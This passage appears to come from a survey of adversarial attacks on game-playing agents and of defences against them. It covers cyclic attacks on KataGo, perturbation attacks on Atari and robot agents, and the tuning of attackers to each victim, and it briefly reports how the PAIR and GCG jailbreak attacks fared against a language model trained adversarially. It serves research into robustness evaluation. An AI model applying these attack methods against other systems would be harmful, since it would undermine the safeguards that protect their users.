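KataGo's developers added each new attack to the program's training after others had found it. Tseng and colleagues automated this process by training a victim and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds, hoping the victim would eventually meet every kind of attack. They also trained a Go program with a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Other researchers have trained victims against whole populations of opponents, or with methods meant to approach a Nash equilibrium, but they have attacked only some of these victims again after training.

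### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues started with Latest, the KataGo network from June 2022, and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the newest adversary and the rest in self-play. When the victim stopped improving against that adversary, they froze the victim and trained the adversary further until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its share of computation.

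The 18% share of attack games was chosen after trial runs in which too many weakened the victim's general play and too few slowed its learning. Because the victim learns only from its own moves, these games supply about 10% of the training data. KataGo's official training starts only a few tenths of a per cent of its games from attack positions. Playing complete games against an adversary teaches the victim less per game than starting from hand-picked positions, but it doesn't require anyone to pick them.

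Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim and arranged the win rates in a grid, with a row for each victim and a column for each adversary. In the fourth victim's row, for example, the third adversary's column shows whether the victim learned to beat the attack it had just trained on, and the fourth adversary's column shows the result of the re-attack. Columns further left show older attacks, and columns further right show adversaries that trained against later victims.

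With at least 16 visits, victims usually beat the adversary they had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, they quickly reached win rates above 95% against the adversary they had trained against, but rarely 100%, even though that adversary generally played poorly. At very low visit counts, they remained vulnerable. The adversaries usually beat the victim they had trained against, most reliably at 16 visits or fewer, and they also beat older victims.

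The victims probably kept their defenses against old attacks because their training data still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries' data did not go back that far, so their success against older victims suggests that the new attacks exploited weaknesses the victims had always had.

The contest ended with a ninth attack and no further defence. The table shows how the final victim did against the adversary from that attack, two others that Tseng and colleagues trained separately, and Latest.

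| Opponent of the final victim | Opponent's total training, in GPU-days | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| Held-out adversary, from an early starting point | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Held-out adversary, from the original cyclic adversary | 2,434 | 91% | 5% | – |
| Latest, with as many visits as the victim | 21,681 | – | 66% | – |

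The ninth adversary's training, including the training it inherited, took 26% as much computation as the victim's total, which includes training the adversaries the victim trained against. The last round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total.

Latest won 66% of its games against the final victim, so the nine rounds had made the victim somewhat weaker overall. The adversary's 59% win rate at 4,096 visits is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a special weakness. Better evidence is that the adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones, which an amateur could prevent.

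All nine adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed territory of their own and let the victim surround a group at its edge. The seventh and eighth relied on kos, positions where players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. The ninth built a small diamond. Someone who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, yet the victims kept losing to new variations. They seem to have learned how to handle particular shapes but not a general rule about rings.

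Training the victims took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The compute needed to find attacks therefore limited how many rounds Tseng and colleagues could run. They suggest looking for ways to produce varied attacks with less compute, so that a victim could train against many more of them.

### Rounds in which the attack failed

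The ninth adversary beat all the earlier victims too, even at 4,096 visits. Some of those victims had seemed robust because their own adversaries, the fifth, sixth and eighth, did poorly against them at 16 visits or more. If the experiment had stopped after the eighth round, the defence might have appeared to work.

The adversary's win rate rose faster in the ninth round than in the fifth, sixth or eighth, which suggests that those victims might still have been harder to attack. Tseng and colleagues consider it equally plausible that the unsuccessful adversaries got stuck refining the first tactic that worked a little. Their training was also less demanding, with victims limited to 32 visits in the fifth round and 16 in the sixth and eighth, compared with up to 512 in the ninth. The sixth and eighth adversaries also trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. During the ninth round, Tseng and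 colleagues changed the victim's settings in training to match those used in evaluation. With so many differences between the rounds, the faster progress in the ninth is weak evidence that its victim was easier to attack.

An adversary that gets stuck may also make the next round of defence less useful. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, calls this a "weak adversary dilemma", in which the attacker stops improving and the victim overfits to it. To address this, the study gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail, instead of just the opposite of the victim's reward. Tseng and colleagues were unsure whether training against their weaker adversaries had helped the victims.

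### Adversaries that had not seen the earlier victims

The ninth adversary had trained against all the intermediate victims, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a held-out adversary that had played no part in the contest. It started from the same early version of the original adversary as the gift adversary had, and it then trained only against the final victim.

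The adversary discovered a ring attack anyway. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. This shape is normally strong, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and then threatens to cut a joint. When the victim connects the joint, it fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones.

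This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. Its win rate at 256 visits passed 60% after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit Latest. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4% of its games, and it had stopped improving.

A second held-out adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, showed a similar pattern, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes for its first few moves. When it plays Black, the victim could win immediately by passing in reply, but a KataGo setting prevents this. With that setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained without the setting would have found another cyclic attack.

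The defence did make the victim harder to beat when it searched more. The original adversary won 97% of its games against Latest at 4,096 visits, while the second held-out adversary, with slightly more training, won only 5% against the hardened victim at the same number of visits. But the ninth adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the 4,096-visit results alone that this much search made the victim safe.

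Tseng and colleagues could not explain why some attacks keep working when the victim searches more and others do not. The ninth adversary and both held-out adversaries trained against victims that searched with at most 512 visits. More training and a better starting point may help, but neither accounts for all the results. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against more search. A held-out adversary that has stopped improving may therefore not have reached its limit.

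### A Go program with a different network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. KataGo's creator suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. A vision transformer instead divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from any other patch directly. If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer should not have it.

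Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. They used no games from existing programs, because the transformer might have learned the same misjudgement from them. The network was not trained on attacks, so it was an ordinarily trained victim. It trained for 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo, and was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans. It won two of its three games against professionals.

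The cyclic weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misevaluated rings even on small 11×11 boards.

The experiment does not identify the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the opponent has the same blind spots as the learner, or something about deep learning in general. They tested only one transformer closely, and it used the same inputs and output layers as KataGo. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might avoid the problem. The experiment is also a poor measure of how much computation an attack needs, because the victim was lightly trained and the adversary had more training in total.

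*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network, called ResTNet. The cyclic attack's average success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper measured this improvement against an existing attack and left the design of other adversarial strategies to future work. The pure transformer resisted the existing attack very well until Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, so an adversary trained further against ResTNet might also be much more successful.

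### Training against a population

If self-play causes the weakness, training against more varied opponents might help. But simply alternating between attack and defence does not guarantee progress. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and the victim wins if the coins match. If the victim shows tails more often than heads, the best adversary always shows heads, so the retrained victim always shows heads too. The next adversary always shows tails, the victim follows, and the cycle repeats. Neither player settles on showing each side half the time, which no opponent can exploit.

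The nine Go victims avoided this kind of cycle, since they still beat old adversaries. Keeping their old games in the training data probably helped. Training against a population extends this approach by making the victim face many opponents at once.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested the idea in two simple games. They alternated between training the victim against a group of frozen opponents and training every opponent against the frozen victim. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so a victim with 80 opponents required 81 times as much total training as a self-play victim.

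They then trained new adversaries against the finished victims, using three for each of five victims in most settings. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to come out ahead against self-play victims, and almost twice as many against victims trained with 80 opponents.

The population-trained victims' advantage was mostly that attacks took longer to succeed. Adversaries that kept training eventually outscored them on average, while adversaries facing self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps. That decline gives self-play victims little protection, because an attacker can save the best version of an adversary. Ranking the methods by scores at the end of the attack would therefore wrongly favor self-play. The self-play victims also varied widely, and some resisted attack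 without any special training, so comparing one victim from each method could easily have given the wrong ranking.

In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The attack succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for messages, which a perfect player would ignore. After the less informed player, the victim, trained against just two opponents, new adversaries that trained for as long as the victim scored only about as well as a normal opponent. Adversaries with twice as much training did somewhat better. Training against more than two opponents brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the game allows only a few broad strategies.

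The extra training might be worthwhile for a defender who has plenty of computing power and can limit how often an attacker plays the victim. But in Laser Tag, 81 times as much training by the defender only about doubled the attacker's work. Czempin and Gleave also used only the original attack from Gleave and colleagues, and they acknowledge that a different attack might do better.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds its population in rounds. In each round, it chooses a mixture of its existing policies, trains a new policy to exploit that mixture and adds the new policy to the population. Each round therefore includes a new attack, but a weak attack can make the mixture seem safer than it is. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that with limited computation, methods like this have to cut short the training of each new policy, which fills the population with under-trained policies. Tseng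 and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible defence for Go, but neither they nor Czempin and Gleave attacked a victim trained with it.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, trained in a large league of agents with different objectives. Some of these agents trained specifically to beat the main agents, which makes AlphaStar an adversarially trained victim. The league produced a program that ranked high among human players. But no one appears to have published a test that froze the finished agents and trained new adversaries against them, so it is unknown how well the league protects against such attacks.

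### Training towards an equilibrium

Other methods aim directly for an equilibrium. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, uses Regularized Nash Dynamics. This method penalizes the policy during self-play for moving too far from a reference policy, which keeps the players from cycling through counter-strategies. When the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

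*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested DeepNash against existing programs and against expert players on the Gravon games platform. According to Zhang and colleagues, it won nearly every match against the programs and ranked third among Gravon's players. These results are evidence of DeepNash's strength, but they don't show how it would perform against an opponent trained to beat a frozen copy of it. Stratego has an estimated 10^535 possible states, too many to calculate exploitability exactly, so how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium remains unknown.

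Researchers still judge new game-playing agents mainly by their results against people. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by ordinary self-play for a strategy game with hidden information. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. KataGo's record against people was at least as impressive before the cyclic attack, so these results cannot show how the new agent would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

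### What PATROL's proof covers

PATROL presents a method for seeking an equilibrium and proves that it works. The method trains several policies for each player, two in the main experiments. It repeatedly finds each policy's strongest opponent among the other player's policies and trains the policy against that opponent for a while. At the end, it selects the strongest policy for each player.

Suppose training produces policies π₁ for the victim and π₂ for its opponent, and V is the victim's expected score. The theorem states that, for every possible adversary π,

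V(π₁, π) ≥ V(π₁, π₂) − ε

Therefore, no adversary can push the victim's score more than ε below its score against π₂. The error ε shrinks as training includes more games. The same guarantee holds for the other player, and together the two guarantees limit the victim's exploitability to 2ε.

This is much stronger than surviving any particular attack, but it depends on the method reaching an approximate equilibrium. The theorem assumes small enough training steps, a sufficiently large network and a smooth value function. It describes the result of enough training, but does not certify a particular finished network or guarantee a specific win rate. Guo and colleagues say it covers games in which both players act simultaneously, not turn-based games like Go or poker.

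The proof also has a questionable step. It derives an inequality for one small change to a policy, then applies it to the whole distance between that policy and the equilibrium. This would work for value functions with a suitably simple shape, but the proof does not justify it for the much more complicated functions the theorem is supposed to cover. The experiments are therefore more convincing evidence for PATROL than the theorem is.

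In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while self-play often did not. Guo and colleagues then trained victims with PATROL for the four robot contests, Pong and StarCraft II, and attacked them with two existing methods. On average, the new adversaries won less often than the victim's own training opponent in all six games. They also won less often than adversaries trained against self-play victims, except in Sumo Ants, where the attacks had little success against either kind of victim.

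Unlike some simpler defences, PATROL did not weaken ordinary play. In Kick and Defend, for example, one of the published robots won 12% of its games against PATROL's policy, compared with 52% against a self-play policy. The re-attacks are good evidence that PATROL improves on self-play, but they do not confirm that it reached an equilibrium in the larger games, because a stronger attack might have found a weakness.

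PATROL lost much of its protection when Peng and colleagues attacked it again. Their adversaries are bystanders in a contest between the victim and another opponent, so the result does not contradict the theorem, which covers only two players. But it shows that PATROL's protection may not extend to settings with more participants.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) also proposes a provable defence against a more general form of the attack. As with PATROL, the guarantee applies only to games and attackers that meet its assumptions.

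### Extending the approach beyond zero-sum games

Lauffer and colleagues used their rational adversaries to train victims as well as to attack them. In the coin-collecting game, a victim that trained with an ordinary adversary ended up scoring zero, while one that trained with a rational adversary learned to play.

The second victim scored 0.65 in training. When attacked again, it scored 0.88 against a new rational adversary and 0.72 against the attack that uses a benchmark agent. The self-play victim had scored higher in training but only 0.16 against the benchmark attack. Adversarial training thus somewhat reduced the reward with the usual partner but greatly improved the result against the most damaging of these rational partners.

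*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models, training an attacker that writes harmful prompts and a defender that learns to handle them. The study tested the trained defender with a fixed set of prompts and with attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR, an automated method that writes readable prompts, succeeded 45% of the time against the original model and 7.2% against the trained defender. GCG, another adaptive attack, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The defence was designed mainly for readable prompts, and against GCG it did slightly worse than an earlier defence, Self-RedTeam, which held the attack to 23.4%.

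## Comparing victims when the attacker alters their observations

Attacks on Go programs take so much computation that researchers have tested only a few victims, usually with one or two new adversaries each. Attacks that alter a victim's observations mostly target Atari players and simple simulated robots, which take hours or at most a day or two to train. Researchers can therefore harden these victims in several ways, run thousands of attackers against each one, and check how much the ranking of victims depends on how well the attacker was tuned.

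### The first attacks on Atari agents

In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three different algorithms to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format. The most vulnerable agents were trained with DQN, an algorithm that predicts the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker lacked the victim's weights and calculated the changes on a different agent trained for the same game.

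At about the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an ordinarily trained Pong agent and then hardened it. They found that altering about 120 frames per game, at moments when the agent predicted it would score, did far more harm than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 in total.

To harden the agent, Kos and Song trained it further on images with random noise or with adversarial changes. They then froze it and attacked again. The retrained agent withstood some adversarial changes, including some larger than those used in retraining. But they calculated the changes in the new test with the same simple formula, and they acknowledge that slower, more thorough methods might still succeed.

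### The perturbation budget

Most later work limits the attacker in the way set out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). At each step, the attacker replaces the true observation s with an altered observation ŝ from the set

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝ_i − s_i| ≤ ε for every i}

where i runs over all the numbers in the observation. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker may change every number by the full budget at every step, but it cannot touch the environment itself.

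For simulated robots, researchers apply the budget to rescaled sensor readings. The budget is usually 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.05 for Walker2d. In Atari games, a budget of 3/255 lets each pixel change by up to three of its 255 brightness steps.

A robustness result holds only for the attack budget tested. When Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou raised the budget on Walker2d from 0.05 to 0.1 in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, one hardened agent's reward under the same type of attack fell from 3,190 to 910.

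As in shared games, freezing the victim gives the attacker a one-player problem, and a high reward under attack doesn't prove the victim is robust, because a better attacker might lower the reward.

### Penalties and learned attackers

Attacking an agent throughout its training, the obvious defence, can stop it from learning the task. In the 2020 experiments on Hopper, an ordinarily trained agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. Without an attack at test time, an agent attacked in half of its training steps scored 174, and one attacked in every step scored 6.

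*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* instead adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D measures how much the altered observation changes the agent's action probabilities, and κ weights the penalty. The agent can keep the penalty low by acting almost the same way whatever the attacker does within the budget. On Hopper, the strongest attack left two versions of this agent with rewards of 1,224 and 1,403, and neither lost any reward when unattacked. Later papers call the method SA-PPO, SA-DQN or SA-Reg.

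A theorem in the same paper motivates the penalty. It limits the expected reward that any attacker within the budget can take away to

α · max D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where the maximum covers all states and all permitted changes. D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. If the probabilities never change, the victim loses nothing. But with a discount of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while the victim's total discounted reward can vary by at most 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore guarantees something useful only when the distance stays below about 1%.

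Acting consistently also doesn't help an agent that has chosen a dangerous course. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. The short bridge is the better choice with clear vision, but in fog even a small error on it could be fatal. A robust agent has to take the wide bridge, and a penalty computed separately at each step gives it no reason to do so.

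*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a method, now often called SA-ATLA, for training an agent against a learned attacker. The two train in alternation, as is usual in adversarial training, and the attacker learns to lower the agent's total reward. This attacker, SA-RL, outputs the altered observation directly, which is difficult to learn when the observation contains thousands of pixels.

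PA-ATLA, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), uses the same schedule with the PA-AD attacker. PA-AD's network only chooses a bad action for the victim, and a separate gradient calculation then finds a change to the observation that pushes the victim towards it. Both methods roughly double the experience needed for training, because the attacker and the agent each have to learn from new attempts at the task.

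Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid training an attacker. Their method, WocaR-RL, works out which actions an attacker could trick the victim into taking in each state, a set they call A_adv(s). A second network then learns Q(s, a), the lowest total reward that could follow action a under attack, by the rule

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

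Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the next state, and the rule averages over random outcomes. The agent learns to prefer actions with high expected reward both with and without an attack. WocaR-RL also includes the penalty for changing actions, and weights it more heavily in states where a mistake would lose more reward.

These defences help. In tests by Liang and colleagues on the Atari game BankHeist, with a perturbation budget of 3/255, a standard gradient attack cut an undefended agent's score from 1,308 to 0 but SA-DQN's only from 1,245 to 1,176. The PA-AD attack lowered SA-DQN's score to 489 and WocaR-RL's from 1,220 to 754, so the gradient attack had left much of their remaining weakness undetected.

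The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two victims. On HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA earned 5,058 against SA-RL, while PA-ATLA earned 4,872. Against PA-AD, SA-ATLA earned 2,576 and PA-ATLA earned 3,840. Each agent did better than the other against the type of attacker it had trained with, though the difference against SA-RL is small compared with the variation between episodes.

### Tuning the attacker to each victim

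Learned attackers have their own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the attacker's network. In 2026, Andam and colleagues tested whether the best settings against one victim also work well against others. They hardened six agents with SA-Reg, SA-ATLA, PA-ATLA, WocaR-RL, RADIAL and their new method, Advis. RADIAL trains an agent on a pessimistic version of its ordinary loss, based on how far an attacker could shift the network's outputs. Advis reweights the experience from ordinary training to estimate the reward the agent would have earned under attack.

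Andam and colleagues first ran PA-AD against each victim with 432 combinations of settings. They varied two learning rates, the network's activation function, the incentive to explore and the limit on the size of each update. For each victim, they took the 5% of combinations that did the most damage, about 22, and measured how much these lists overlapped using Jaccard similarity. This divides the number of combinations on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four combinations in common would score 4/40, or 0.1.

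The similarity was low, so an attacker among the strongest against one victim was often not among the strongest against another. This makes sense because each frozen victim presents the attacker with a different learning problem, and settings that suit one may fail on another.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose two victims face an attacker with two possible settings, and earn these rewards:

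| Attacker's setting | Victim A's reward | Victim B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Y | 4,000 | 500 |

A researcher who tunes the attacker on victim A will choose setting X. With X, B looks far more robust because it scores 3,500 and A scores 1,000. Trying both settings on both victims shows that B can fall to 500, so B is the weaker one. Someone developing a new defence could easily make this mistake by tuning the attacker on an older agent and then using it unchanged on the new one.

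To reduce this risk, Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They ran 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers. Robust Sarsa learns how much reward the frozen victim can expect after each action, then alters observations to steer the victim towards bad actions. The attackers covered 776 distinct combinations of settings, with repeats using different random seeds. Evaluating all six agents took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot.

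The type of attack that papers describe as strongest is not always the one that lowers a victim's reward the most. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA earned a reward of 3,737 under the best PA-AD attack and 4,701 under the best SA-RL attack, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. Advis's lowest reward was 2,155, so PA-ATLA would have ranked above it if Andam and colleagues had left out Robust Sarsa.

The ranking of the attacks also changes with the task. *CIVA* attacked frozen, ordinarily trained agents of one design, DreamerV3, with a budget of 24/255. The MAD attack, which looks for the change that alters the victim's action most, reduced the agent's reward by 2% on a walking task and by 67% in Pong. PA-AD reduced it by only 19% in Pong. Each percentage is an average over only five episodes, but the gap between MAD's two results is very large.

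### The 2022 and 2026 results

On HalfCheetah, the new tests reversed much of the earlier ranking. The "worst" columns give each agent's lowest reward under any of the attacks.

| Defence | Liang and colleagues, unattacked | Liang and colleagues, worst | Andam and colleagues, unattacked | Andam and colleagues, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | −660 | – | – |
| SA-Reg | 3,632 | 2,512 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
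| RADIAL | 4,724 | 2,674 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,157 | 2,576 | 5,401 | 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,840 | 4,294 | 1,934 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,032 | 4,269 | 5,666 | −89 |
| Advis | – | – | 4,781 | 4,111 |

WocaR-RL previously had the best worst-case result, but in the 2026 tests it had the worst. It earned the highest reward of the six agents when unattacked, 5,666, but one attacker reduced its reward to −89. SA-Reg earned less when unattacked, but its reward never fell below 3,796.

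Stronger attackers cannot explain all the results in the table. Trying more attackers against the same agent can only lower its worst result, but the worst results of SA-Reg and RADIAL rose by more than 1,000 points. The agents or the task must therefore have changed too, so badly tuned attackers may not be the only reason WocaR-RL looked robust in 2022.

Andam and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator and gave every agent the same small network without memory, whereas the WocaR-RL agent of 2022 had a recurrent network. They trained all six agents for 2 million steps, while Liang and colleagues had trained SA-ATLA for about 5 million. They also found that the original RADIAL code used a different loss from the one in the RADIAL paper, and they used the paper's loss.

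WocaR-RL's worst-case estimate also changed. The original code assumed an attacker with a budget of only 0.01, while the new version gradually raised this to the full budget. Andam and colleagues also state that they didn't add SA-Reg's penalty to other methods, although WocaR-RL's design includes such a penalty. Their own description of WocaR-RL includes it too, so it is unclear whether the tested agent had it.

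The result of −89 therefore applies to the 2026 version of WocaR-RL and may not apply to the original agent. Running the large set of attackers against agents saved from the 2022 experiments would separate the effect of better attacks from that of different victims. The low overlap between the lists of best settings is stronger evidence for tuning attackers separately, because it comes from agents that shared one simulator and one network design.

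Andam and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since their own method achieved the best worst-case result on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, its lead over RADIAL was only 83 points, with three training runs per method. On Hopper, Advis had the highest reward under attack, 1,569, but the lowest without an attack, 2,600. They used the same full set of attackers to choose each defence's final settings and to report its results, so all the defences may look somewhat better than they would against new attackers.

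They didn't include an undefended agent in their robustness results, although they included plain PPO when comparing training times. The defences can therefore be ranked against each other, but the results don't show how much any of them improves on no defence. This matters most for WocaR-RL, which may have been no more robust than an ordinarily trained agent under the same conditions. Liang and colleagues did test an undefended agent, and all five of their defences did much better than it under attack.

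### Worst-case and tail-average scores

Researchers have to decide how to summarize the thousands of results for each victim. The average and the median can both hide severe failures. When Andam and colleagues compared five agents, the one that ranked first on both measures failed catastrophically against some attackers.

The minimum shows the worst failure but ignores every other result. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise that averages the reward against the most damaging fraction α of the attackers. This α is unrelated to the constant in the theorem above. Suppose two victims each face the same ten attackers. Victim A earns 1,000 against one attacker and 4,000 against each of the other nine. Victim B earns 2,000 against one, 2,200 against another and 3,000 against each of the remaining eight.

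| Measure | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3,700 | 2,820 |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 2,500 | 2,100 |
| CVaR, worst 10% (here the minimum) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Victim A is better on every measure except the last. An operator who cannot tolerate a single serious failure should prefer B, while one who expects a range of attackers might prefer A. The ranking also depended on the measure on Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-Reg when Andam and colleagues counted at most the worst 2% of attackers, but lost when they counted more.

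Unlike the minimum, CVaR depends on how many weak attackers the researcher includes. Adding ten useless attackers to the example would put two attackers in the worst 10% instead of one, and victim A's score would rise from 1,000 to 2,500 although the victim hadn't changed. CVaR scores are therefore comparable only when the victims face the same range of attackers.

A smaller search may be enough to find an attack close to the strongest. Andam and colleagues also tried between 7 and 56 random combinations of Robust Sarsa settings against PA-ATLA. None of these searches beat the full grid, but the larger ones came close. The test covered only one type of attack and one defence.

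### Changes outside the budget

All of these defences prepare the agent for small, independent changes to each number it observes. But cameras and screens also vary in brightness, sharpness and position. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested hardened Atari agents against such changes. The attacker applies the same brightening, blur, rotation or shift to every frame, so it needs no access to the victim's network.

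Korkmaz concludes that ordinarily trained agents are more robust to these changes than agents hardened with SA-DQN's method or RADIAL. The strongest evidence comes from varying the size of each change. Across brightness shifts from 3.1 to 20, a hardened agent's score collapsed while an ordinary agent's hardly changed. A shift of 20 is far larger than the budgets in the defence papers, assuming the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The result therefore doesn't contradict those papers, but it shows that hardening can make an agent worse at handling changes it wasn't trained for.

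Korkmaz's comparison at fixed settings is less clear. It measures damage as a fraction of the most the agent could lose, so 0 means no loss and 1 means total failure.

| Change | Game | SA-DQN's method | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | BankHeist | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Blur | Pong | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Brightness and contrast | BankHeist | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
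| Brightness and contrast | Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Shift | BankHeist | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

In BankHeist, blur ruined the ordinary agent's performance but barely affected the agent hardened with SA-DQN's method. Most of the other changes ruined the performance of all three agents, so we can't tell from them which agent was more robust. Korkmaz reused the settings from the tests on ordinary agents and notes that they were not optimized against the hardened ones. As with learned attackers, a single shared setting is a poor basis for ranking victims, and varying the size of the change gives a fairer comparison.

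The tests on hardened agents covered only two games, so they justify caution about these defences more than a general rule that hardening reduces robustness. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also by Korkmaz, repeats the conclusion that this kind of training limits how well agents generalize. Liang and colleagues had already acknowledged Korkmaz's earlier warning that hardened agents may be sensitive to new kinds of change. They tested WocaR-RL only within the usual budget and left other attacks, such as a conspicuous patch in the image, to future work.

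## Choosing and reporting victims

Conclusions about robustness in Go, the robot contests and Atari have changed when researchers chose another victim, gave the same victim more search or retuned the attacker. Published guidance on testing defences, most of it written for image classifiers, covers some of the choices researchers make about victims. Other rules have no published source and are inferences from the experiments on game-playing agents.

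### What each outcome supports

The table covers frozen and adversarially trained victims, and successful and failed attacks on each. Its entries are inferences from the experiments. An attack counts as successful if the adversary does clearly better than the appropriate baseline, such as a 50% win rate in Go.

| Victim and outcome | Claim about this victim | Claim about its training method | Claim about a defence |
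|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained, attack succeeds | Proves a weakness at the tested settings | One example, which may be an accident of one training run | None, but the victim can serve as an undefended control |
| Ordinarily trained, attack fails | This attacker found no weakness | Weak evidence, since a victim from another seed may lose | None, and the attack is unsuitable for testing a defence on similar victims |
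| Hardened, attack succeeds | Proves that a weakness remains | Proves that the hardening can leave a weakness | Refutes full protection; partial protection needs a comparison with a control |
| Hardened, attack fails | The victim resists this attacker | Weak evidence, for the same reason as above | A replay supports protection against the old attack; a re-attack supports protection against attackers with similar access and computation |

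A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attacker might have succeeded. An attack that fails on ordinary victims also can't test a defence. In Sumo, for example, the ants mostly resisted the attack without any hardening, so if a hardened ant also resisted it, that wouldn't show that the hardening had worked.

### Which victims each claim needs

A claim about a product should be tested on the configuration people use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise attacking the whole defended system end to end and releasing the exact model tested. For a Go program, the whole system includes the search and the rules. Wang and colleagues beat KataGo at 10 million visits, but that much search takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The result shows that search is not a practical fix for the weakness.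 To learn how the program will perform on their own computer, users need a test at the number of visits they use.

Small differences in the victim's settings between training and evaluation can also affect results. In matches, KataGo chooses its move partly by how reliable the search's estimate of that move is, but this option is normally off during its training. Tseng and colleagues initially trained adversaries with the option off and found that the victim played much more strongly in evaluation. When they attacked the transformer, the adversary's win rate was about 14% higher in training than in evaluation until they matched the victim's settings.

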